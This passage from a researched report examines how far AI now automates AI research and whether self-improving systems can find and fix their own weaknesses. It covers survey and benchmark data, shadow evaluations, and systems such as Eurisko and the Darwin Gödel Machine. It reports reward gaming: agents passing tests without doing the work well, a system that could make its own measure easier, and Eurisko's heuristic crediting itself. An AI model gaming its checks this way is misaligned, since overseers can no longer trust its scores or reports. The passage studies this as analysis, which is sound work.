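6. Communicate findings and decisions.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies these categories to the output of the company's coding agents. Every category grew between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring of training runs grew notably after that. High-level planning remained a minimal share. This suggests that researchers rarely hand planning over to the agents, but measuring the amount of output exaggerates the gap between planning and the other categories. A decision to drop a project can take one sentence, while a program can take thousands of lines, so planning would produce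 little text even if AI did all of it.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day that a member of the research staff worked. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time.

### Writing code

Coding is the part of AI research that companies have automated most. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

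Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to estimate how much eight times as much code increases research productivity. Suppose research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and researchers used to spend half their time on each. Even if coding became instant, they could at most double the other work, so they would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise means the proportions have changed, and researchers now produce code they would once have done without. If this extra code can partly replace other work, the gain is larger. With an elasticity of substitution of one and equal weights, eight times as much code and the same amount of other work would make research about 2.8 times as productive. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

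Some of the extra code is for work that people had put off. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic had managed without them, so we can't infer much from them about the speed of its research.

In March, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

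Even an accurate productivity figure would not show how much faster AI improves. Anthropic has estimated that doubling its overall progress through productivity gains would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast.

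Agents also complete more of their coding tasks than they used to. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude's success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another Claude model judged whether the tasks succeeded, and it may overlook the same faults as the model that did the work. At OpenAI, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

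### Running experiments

AI does very well at experiments when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

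In a more demanding project, Claude designed the experiments. The question was whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The strong model's score was expected to fall between the weak supervisor's own score and the score the strong model gets after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of this gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

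If the people worked ordinary weeks, the agents had around ten times as many working hours, but $18,000 is still cheap for such a result. The result has more serious limits. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the agents' method, which scored extremely well on the test, did not transfer cleanly to the full-scale models where it was supposed to be useful.

OpenAI reports that its researchers were each running more experiments in August 2026 than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Agents probably helped, but the company's computing power also grew a lot. People sometimes still have to find out why an experiment went wrong. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) mentions that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

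### How long can AI work alone?

METR's time horizons offer a rough measure of how much work AI can do without help. Anthropic summarises the results for its own models:

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | A year later | About 1½ hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A year after that | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

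If time horizons continued to double about every four months, AI could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI can complete AI research projects that last months.

The last figure in the table is a lower limit. METR said that Mythos Preview was "at the upper end" of what it could measure without new tasks. To estimate a time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and it had too few that were long enough. Longer tasks are expensive to add. Understanding AI explains that METR timed hired programmers doing its tasks, one of which took about eight hours. To time a month-long project the same way, METR would have to pay a programmer for a month.

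Even a model with a time horizon of several days might spend all of them on a question that was not worth asking.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude models only what had happened up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, decided whether the AI's suggestion or the researcher's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

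Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so the test does not show that Mythos Preview had better judgement than they did. It is better evidence of improvement from one model to the next, since both models were tested on the same moments. There were only 129 moments, so each percentage could be off by about 8 points in either direction.

Choosing a good next step is also a smaller task than choosing a good research question. Anthropic says people are still better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

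### The shadow evaluations

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) test these larger decisions most directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They worked with the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They asked an agent to answer each paper's main question independently, a method they call shadow evaluation. The agent could not look up the answers because they had not been published.

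The model was Claude Opus 4.8, running in a scaffold called OpenClaw. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 for model usage, additional credit for experiments, and full internet access. The original researchers then graded its papers as conference reviewers would.

| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN, a model for data in tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
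| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

They clearly rejected both. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, and the directions they first proposed closely resembled those the human researchers had taken. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them after getting negative results. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Both finished with hours left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

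The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The reviews identified many of the faults that human reviewers later found, so AI could recognise much of what was wrong, at least when its task was to review a paper. But the agents responded by adding caveats to the text instead of changing their plans and running better experiments. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, report that the research team disagreed about the cause. Some members thought the agents lacked creativity, and others thought they could not move past their early conclusions.

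Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. A rejection alone would be weak evidence that the papers were bad, because reviewers at such conferences often disagree. When NeurIPS ran its selection twice on the same papers, about half of those accepted the first time would have been rejected the second time. Scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are stronger evidence, since they came from people who had spent months on the question.

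The scaffold, the software around the model, may explain some of the failures, since it partly determines how the model budgets time and decides when to ask for a review. Kirgis and colleagues checked this by repeating one of the two studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own scaffold, Codex, and found nearly all the same failures. They also planned a larger study with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. The published results describe models from the middle of 2026, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

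### Ideas that a proof can check

One of those stronger models had an idea of a kind people often say AI cannot have. In November 2026, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had looked for such an algorithm for decades.

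Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas behind their result were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra. They themselves verified, simplified and clarified the result. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who discussed it in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), says that using AI this way has become standard in his field.

So it is no longer plausible that AI can only carry out other people's ideas. But this work didn't require two of the hardest parts of empirical AI research, which are deciding whether a question is worth asking and judging ambiguous results. The question was already famous, and a proof is either right or wrong, so a model can try many ideas and keep the one that works.

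Unreliable tests make this much harder. Suppose an AI has 1,000 research ideas, of which 10 are good. A test that is wrong one time in ten approves 9 of the good ideas but also 99 of the bad ones, so only about 8 per cent of the ideas it approves are good. In the shadow evaluations, poor tests instead led the agents to reject promising ideas, and the agents didn't see that the tests were at fault.

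Skill at mathematics could still help with research of this kind. Finding a proof takes persistence and a willingness to switch approaches, both of which the agents lacked. GPT-6.2 Astra may have more of both than Opus 4.8 had. A shadow evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra would test this by showing whether a model that can solve a decades-old theoretical problem can also design a convincing experiment.

AI companies may not need such a model for some time, because much of their work has a clear measure of success. Anthropic, like Genewein and colleagues, argues that most progress is incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to make existing systems faster and cheaper, but they doubt that gains on measurable tasks alone will lead to broad self-improvement.

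### From single tasks to the whole company

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Marina Favaro and Peter Wright of Anthropic propose three measures for the public to follow: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August.

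Favaro and Wright divide the work into 378 task categories. The overall share does not show which of these AI leads or how much progress depends on them. If the 26 per cent is mostly coding and monitoring, it could rise much further while humans still chose all the research directions. In one extrapolation, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and possibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than earlier ones.

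A company's overall rate of progress better shows whether automating these tasks has helped, because a bottleneck anywhere in the process would lower it. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring this rate, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on unreleased models, staff and computing power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

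Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts Anthropic's rate of model improvement at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

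METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. If so, on the central estimate, AI's help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. This is closer to Redwood Research's view of how productivity affects progress than to Anthropic's, although the comparison depends on how productive the staff had become.

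Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If METR is right, AI's weakness at choosing questions has not yet much slowed progress on well-specified tasks. Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The finding is also weak evidence about abilities that benchmarks don't measure.

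### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

AI can double the pace of research without starting an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research about 9 per cent more productive, below the 15 per cent needed for acceleration to sustain itself.

A threshold of this kind depends on how much algorithms must improve to gain a point, and on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a point requires algorithms to be 30 per cent more efficient, and that each 1 per cent gain in efficiency slows further efficiency growth by half a per cent. Each point then slows growth by about 15 per cent, and research has to become about 15 per cent more productive to restore the earlier rate.

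Algorithmic progress is hard to measure. One measure is how much less computing power it takes to match GPT-2 at predicting text. By that measure, algorithms became 700 times as efficient between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a full account would also have to include useful abilities and allow for improvements that work only at large scale. The biggest unknowns they list include how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside companies, how companies divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

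The 9 per cent figure comes from engineers' own reports, so it has the same problems as other staff surveys. This table shows how much the answer depends on those reports, assuming that AI has gained 16 points since coding agents appeared. That is slightly more than a year of progress at the rate Epoch AI has measured.

| Total rise in research productivity | Gain per point |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.4% |
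| 4-fold | 9.1% |
| 8-fold | 13.9% |
| 9.4-fold | 15% |

If staff produce only twice as much as they would without AI, the gain is far below the threshold, though it would nearly reach it if productivity had risen as much as the amount of code. Engineers also do only part of the work, so helping them may not speed up research as a whole by the same amount.

The 9 per cent could also be too low, because it is an average over a period in which AI's usefulness was rising, and the newest models may add more per point. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues also think AI has not reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. Like Tadepalli's, this calibration puts AI close enough to the threshold that better data could change the answer.

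METR's result does not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the threshold is defined for a fixed number of people and chips, and AI companies have been adding both.

### Two readings of the same trend

Two essays from 2026 start from mostly the same facts and reach different conclusions. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI has become central to AI development but expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He thinks much of the potential gain will be lost to friction.

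One source of friction is that agents are good at improving a single measure, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty of post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a useful product, lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other things. He remembers great excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, which searched automatically for better network designs and settings, but it never changed his job.

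Large numbers of agents are also hard to use well. A researcher gains a lot from three or four, but Lambert thinks few people could come up with 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Agents that run on similar models also tend to suggest similar solutions. He expects the final bottleneck to be the intuition of a few excellent researchers and the time it takes to run experiments. People will also keep arguing about who gets the computing power.

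In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball agrees about several of these weaknesses. He says that models often fail completely at coming up with interesting hypotheses, and that arguments over computing power will be much harder to automate than coding. But he doubts that AI needs great ideas of its own to transform research, because a brilliant researcher with many automated assistants could test far more ideas than before.

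Ball imagines a company with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 improve existing methods and 200 explore new ones. Human researchers already make algorithms about four times as efficient each year, according to Dario Amodei. With ten times as many researchers, the group improving existing methods might achieve ten times the gain, though Ball considers this unlikely. It might only double the rate of improvement, or raise it by a fifth if people had already found most of the possible improvements. The group exploring new methods would also work faster, but might run short of good ideas or need new data from the physical world.

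METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, which is close to the middle of Ball's range. The estimate also fits Lambert's account, because he expected 2026 to feel like a huge step as companies used AI to improve their whole workflow. Lambert doubted that AI would soon make truly novel discoveries. The minimum spanning tree algorithm is evidence against that, at least in mathematics, but the shadow evaluations support his view of empirical research. Ball and Lambert differ more clearly about what happens once companies have automated most of their engineering. If Lambert is right about the frictions, the pace should then level off, perhaps at about twice the old rate. If it keeps rising, either AI has learned to choose good questions or research needs fewer of them than he thinks.

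## Can a self-improving system find and repair its own weak points?

The main reply to the fear that self-improvement will stall is that improving a necessary capability becomes more valuable as it falls behind, so a sensible laboratory or AI system will move its effort there. For example, if AI progress slows because AI is bad at choosing research questions, companies will have a strong incentive to make it better at choosing them.

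### Why effort should move to the bottleneck

The reply follows from the formula for two processes whose resource use adds up, 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. If the second process is ten times as efficient as the first, the first uses ten-elevenths of the total resources. A 1 per cent gain in the first process's efficiency then raises overall efficiency, A, by about 0.91 per cent, compared with about 0.09 per cent for the same gain in the second. A laboratory should therefore work on the weaker process unless a 1 per cent gain there takes more than ten times the resources.

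Moving effort in this way can make a large difference. Suppose both processes start with an efficiency of 2, and the laboratory has the resources for ten doublings in total.

| Doublings of the first process | Doublings of the second | Final A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 |

In the top row, a burst of growth has ended. In the bottom row, the same amount of work makes the whole system 32 times as efficient as at the start.

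A weakness that is hard to fix still slows overall progress. If each doubling of the first process takes nine times as much work as a doubling of the second, doubling both takes ten units of work instead of two. Progress continues, but in the long run it is five times slower than if both were as easy as the second.

The incentive to fix a weakness also depends on how easily one part can replace the other. Adding costs corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Suppose the elasticity were 2 and one part were ten times as productive as the other. A 1 per cent gain in the stronger part would then raise output by 0.76 per cent, and the same gain in the weaker part would raise it by 0.24 per cent. The laboratory would have less reason to fix the weakness, but the weakness would also do less harm.

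Rapid recent gains in vision suggest that developers work on weak points. Some systems automate the process. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), describes one called CoDA, which turns a model's failures into programs that generate practice for its current weaknesses.

The reply works only if someone or something notices the weakness, progress on it can be measured, and the system can work on it.

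### Noticing the weakness

The costs in the formula show which process is weaker, but actual research provides no such breakdown. Liu and colleagues point out that a failure can originate in any component of a system or in how the components interact. A scientific result depends on many connected steps, from reading earlier work to analysing the data, so it is hard to credit or blame any one decision.

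The agents in the shadow evaluations had this problem, because they blamed their ideas for what was really a weakness in their experiments.

One way to find a bottleneck is to replace one part at a time with a better one and see how much the whole improves. While people still have better research judgement than AI, a laboratory can let a person make the decisions and compare the results with the AI's. Once AI's judgement is better than anyone's, the laboratory will have no better substitute to try, so it will be harder to tell how much judgement is limiting the research.

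The value of a change may also appear only later. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a program that rates each version of an agent by the potential of all its descendants. Liu and colleagues report that an agent's present score can be a poor guide to how productive its descendants will be. A system that always keeps the highest-scoring version could therefore discard one that would have led to a better successor.

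### When a better score does not mean a better system

Goodhart's law is a particular danger for self-improving systems, because they generate many candidates and keep those with the best scores, some of which are good by luck. Suppose the candidates' true quality and the errors in their scores both follow bell curves of the same width. A candidate that scores 3 points above average is then expected to be only 1.5 points better than average. If the candidates later become more alike, so that their quality varies half as much while the errors stay the same size, the same score means an expected advantage of only 0.6 points.

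Retesting the winner on fresh problems corrects for luck, but it does not help if the system has found a way to score well without doing the work well. For example, a coding agent might write a program that passes every test of a certain kind but breaks something those tests never cover.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how much benchmark scores can differ from usefulness. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, AI fixes real problems in open-source software and automatic tests check the fixes. METR asked four people who maintain such software to review 296 AI-written fixes as if deciding whether to accept them. The reviewers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

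The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 per cent of them. METR adjusted the AI models' results for this strictness. Even so, the models' success rates were about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the fixes than when automatic tests did, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected fixes only had poor style, but others broke other code or did not solve the problem.

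Scores on the automatic tests also rose about 10 points a year faster than scores based on the maintainers' decisions. METR calls this weak evidence, and the difference is not statistically significant among models that were the best of their time.

These results reflect the test conditions more than the limits of AI. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far behind today's best.

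Replacing the tests with maintainers' decisions would not completely solve the problem. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 accepted bug fixes, which found that acceptance is a weak indicator of the code's later quality. It also cites older research in which a contributor's connections to a project raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that programmers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject other correct solutions. OpenAI adds that such flaws are easier to detect now than they were a short time ago. AI could therefore help repair the measures that guide its improvement. But a system that changes both itself and its measure might raise its score by making the measure easier, so Liu and colleagues recommend checking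 it against an independent standard.

Most research ideas can't be tested quickly. Participant 21 in the interviews by Field and colleagues suggested testing how well models judge ideas. The participant saw this ability as the milestone to watch and might take better results as a sign that an intelligence explosion was closer. A model that judged ideas well could give feedback on the skills that are hardest to measure. But a benchmark of judgement is subject to Goodhart's law too, since a model might learn which ideas reviewers like instead of which ones are good.

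### Being able to work on the weakness

A system can identify its own weakness exactly and still be unable to fix it. A coding agent that can rewrite its tools, but not the language model it runs on, cannot repair a weakness in the model. A system may also lack the data needed for the repair, which Reed expects to come only from real-world use.

In other cases, repairing a weakness requires the skill that is missing. Improving an AI's judgement about experiments, for example, requires running experiments, and choosing them well takes that same judgement. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) gives the example of a program that practises writing poetry. It might become a much better poet without getting better at editing its own code, so its progress would not help it make further progress.

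For about fifty years, people have built programs that improve themselves or their own solutions. The table shows what five of these programs could change.

| Program | What it could change | What people kept fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Its concepts and rules of thumb | The basic way of representing each new field |
| AlphaZero | The connections in its neural network | The learning algorithm and the rules of the game |
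| AlphaEvolve | Programs that solve a given problem | The basic search procedure and the scoring |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its tools, instructions and way of working | The language model, the tests, and the choice of which versions to develop |
| Hyperagents | All of that, plus its procedure for making changes | The language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of versions |

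### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat built Eurisko to repair a weakness in his 1976 program AM. AM explored mathematics using heuristics, rules of thumb that led it to promising topics and rated its discoveries. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown concluded that AM was ultimately limited because it could not find powerful new heuristics for the fields it uncovered. Its original heuristics became less useful the further it moved from where it had started.

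Lenat's planned repair was to treat heuristics as one more field for the program to explore, so that it would discover better ones. This proved much harder than he expected. AM had worked by making small changes to pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that these changes often produced interesting mathematical concepts. Similar changes to a heuristic almost always produced a useless one.

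Lenat therefore had to fix the weakness that had made Eurisko's search for new rules fail himself, by designing a new language in which small changes to heuristics were more likely to make sense. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich considered this the critical factor, because people had to engineer a suitable representation for each new field that Eurisko entered.

Eurisko's best-known success came in a 1981 tournament of the game Traveller, in which players design fleets of up to 100 ships. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* reports that Eurisko won easily and became the top-ranked player in the United States. Lenat had regularly reviewed its results and removed heuristics he thought were bad, and he gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit.

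Eurisko also ran into Goodhart's law. Its ratings were supposed to reflect usefulness, but one of its new heuristics quickly earned almost the highest possible rating without contributing anything. Lenat found that whenever the program made a valuable discovery, the heuristic added its own name to the list of contributors.

Neither AM nor Eurisko led to sustained self-improvement. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, wrote of AM that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared". No series of scores shows exactly where Eurisko's gains levelled off.

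### AlphaZero and AlphaEvolve

AlphaZero had a much better source of feedback, because it played against itself and the rules determined who won. Its opponent improved as it did, which exposed many of its remaining weaknesses. In chess, it started with random moves and within hours overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program at the time. In a later 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

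AlphaZero's chess rating rose steeply at first and then almost levelled off. The learning algorithm never changed, as Zhang and colleagues note, so the system became better at chess but not at learning. The algorithm carried over to other games, but the network had to be trained anew for each one.

Even with perfect scoring, a system can miss its own weak points. KataGo, a superhuman Go program that also learned mainly from self-play, had a weakness involving large circular groups of stones. Researchers found it by training another program to attack KataGo. In 2023 a strong amateur used that program's strategy to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo. KataGo had usually played against copies of itself, which did not exploit the weakness.

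AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for better programs. A language model suggests changes to a program, a scoring program tests the results, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method. It can work on any problem, but only if the solutions can be scored automatically.

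Liu and colleagues classify AlphaEvolve as a system that improves its output, because its solutions usually do not change AlphaEvolve itself. One solution did help AlphaEvolve indirectly, by speeding up the training of Google's Gemini models, which it runs on. The solution made a kernel used in that training 23 per cent faster, but this cut total training time by only 1 per cent, which implies that the kernel had taken up about 5 per cent of the total. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved at most that 5 per cent, so the next large gain had to come from somewhere else.

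### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks an earlier version of the agent, favouring high scorers with few descendants.
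2. It examines that version's test records and proposes a new feature.
3. The chosen version writes the feature into its own code.
4. The new version takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the agent's score on a sample of SWE-bench Verified rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate run, its score on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. One new feature let the agent edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it. Another had the agent make several attempts at a task and use a language model to choose the best.

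Two comparisons suggest that the design mattered. When the original agent made all the changes, so that improvements in coding never helped produce later ones, progress soon tapered off. When the system kept only the latest version, one bad change made later progress harder. The best agent's own ancestry included two falls in score, so a system that rejected every change that lowered the score would not have found it. Zhang and colleagues did not establish where the full system would level off, so a longer run might have produced further gains.

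Some of the gains carried over to other tests. The agent that had improved itself on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, almost as much as the one that had practised there. In the other direction, the gain was much smaller, from 20 to 24.5 per cent. The improved code also worked with other language models:

| Language model | SWE-bench score with the original agent | With the improved agent |
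|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% | 50% |
| o3-mini | 23% | 33% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 59.5% |

The same improvements raised the score by 10 points with one model and about 40 with another. The benefit of better tools therefore depends on the model, which the agent could not change. METR's study used the same benchmark, so maintainers would probably have rejected some of the solutions counted in these scores too.

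The Darwin Gödel Machine had a great advantage because its test and its method of self-improvement both required coding, so a better score usually meant that it was better at changing itself. But people had written the procedure for choosing what to improve, and the agent could not edit it.

### Hyperagents and self-modification outside coding

*Hyperagents* tested what happens without that advantage. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median score of zero on two tasks outside coding. It did much better when people rewrote its fixed procedure for each task, so people had again repaired the weak point.

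A hyperagent has one program that does the task and another that makes changes, and it can edit both. The table shows median results from five runs, after 80 rounds for coding and 100 for the other tasks. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Task | Original score | Final score | Existing human-designed solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, on Polyglot | 0.08 | 0.27 | – |
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
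| Designing rewards for training a simulated robot | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The rise from 0 to 0.71 exaggerates the improvement. The original program scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and guessing would have scored 0.5 if the conferences had accepted half the papers. The robot result is more impressive because the system had practised designing rewards for walking but was tested on designing rewards for raising the robot's body as high as possible. It usually found rewards that made the robot jump, whereas the customised Darwin Gödel Machine often found rewards that only made it stand tall.

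The hyperagents also added tools for finding their own mistakes, including a record of scores and a memory of what earlier versions had learned. In one run, a version that predicted decisions about papers was right 63 per cent of the time but accepted only 25 per cent of them. Later changes overcorrected, producing a version that accepted 94 per cent and was right only 52 per cent of the time. The system identified the overcorrection in its notes and set stricter rules for acceptance in the next change.

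In this case, a system found a weakness, measured it and tried to fix it. It could do so because it had the conferences' actual decisions to compare with its own. The NeurIPS experiment with repeated reviews showed that such decisions are a poor measure of quality, so the system was learning to imitate reviewers and not necessarily to recognise good research.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the ability to improve had become more general. They gave hyperagents that had practised on papers and robots a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. For this test, they stopped the change-making program from altering itself. They measured the gain as the rise in score after 50 rounds.

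| What they carried over from the earlier tasks | Median gain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Only the program that does the task | 0.10 |
| Only the program that makes changes | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Almost all the benefit came from a better way of making changes, even though the hyperagents had learned it on unrelated tasks. This is good evidence that skill at self-improvement can transfer outside coding. It also shows how replacing one part of a system at a time can identify which part is important.

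The gains soon levelled off, however. When the change-making program could alter itself over 200 rounds, it reached a final score of 0.64, barely above the 0.63 it had reached in 50 rounds without altering itself. Hyperagents that started from nothing reached 0.61 in 200 rounds, and the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier practice sped up progress at first but did little to raise the final score.

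Improving an already good program was harder. When the system started with a human-designed grader, accuracy on the full benchmark rose only from 56 to 60 per cent. The language model stayed the same throughout, which may have limited the gain. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Do gains in the ability to improve compound?

A system can produce better and better agents without becoming better at producing them. For an intelligence explosion, the system's ability to make improvements also has to grow, and each gain has to help produce the next. The most direct way to test for this is to give the old and new versions of an improvement process the same starting system and the same resources, and see which improves that system more.

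Liu and colleagues describe two studies that did this. In MetaRSI-v1, the system being improved gained 7.2 points in the second round with the revised process and 4.9 with the original. Over five rounds, it gained 26.2 points with the revised process and 20.7 with the original. The revised process was more productive, though the comparison leaves out the resources used to revise it. With both processes, the gain shrank from each round to the next, so progress slowed instead of accelerating.

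In AIDE², a system that rewrites AI research agents, one of the agents it had discovered took over making the improvements. After three runs of 50 steps each, this agent and the original process both scored about 0.78, differing by 0.002. Three runs are too few to rule out a small advantage for either.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a wider review. It finds that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve, as opposed to improving within a fixed method. Most self-improvement loops level off quickly. Without outside feedback, language models often fail to correct their own reasoning, and revising an answer can make it worse.

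They suggest that the missing ability is introspection, meaning that a system can simulate its own workings and use the results to decide what to change. They compare this to John von Neumann's idea that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. They prove that a fully introspective program is possible, but their claim that self-improving language models need introspection is a hypothesis. AI companies already improve models that nobody fully understands, so improving a system does not seem to require understanding it completely.

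The experiments so far are weak evidence about what a leading AI company could achieve. They ran for days or weeks, mostly on older models, and in many of them the system could not change its underlying model. A company can train a new model, build better tests and bring in people when the process gets stuck.

Liu and colleagues therefore leave open whether gains in the ability to improve can compound over many generations. Researchers would have to show that each new improvement process makes more progress than its predecessor from the same starting point, after accounting for the resources used to create it. They would also need tests that the system cannot alter, and enough generations to distinguish lasting acceleration from a temporary one.
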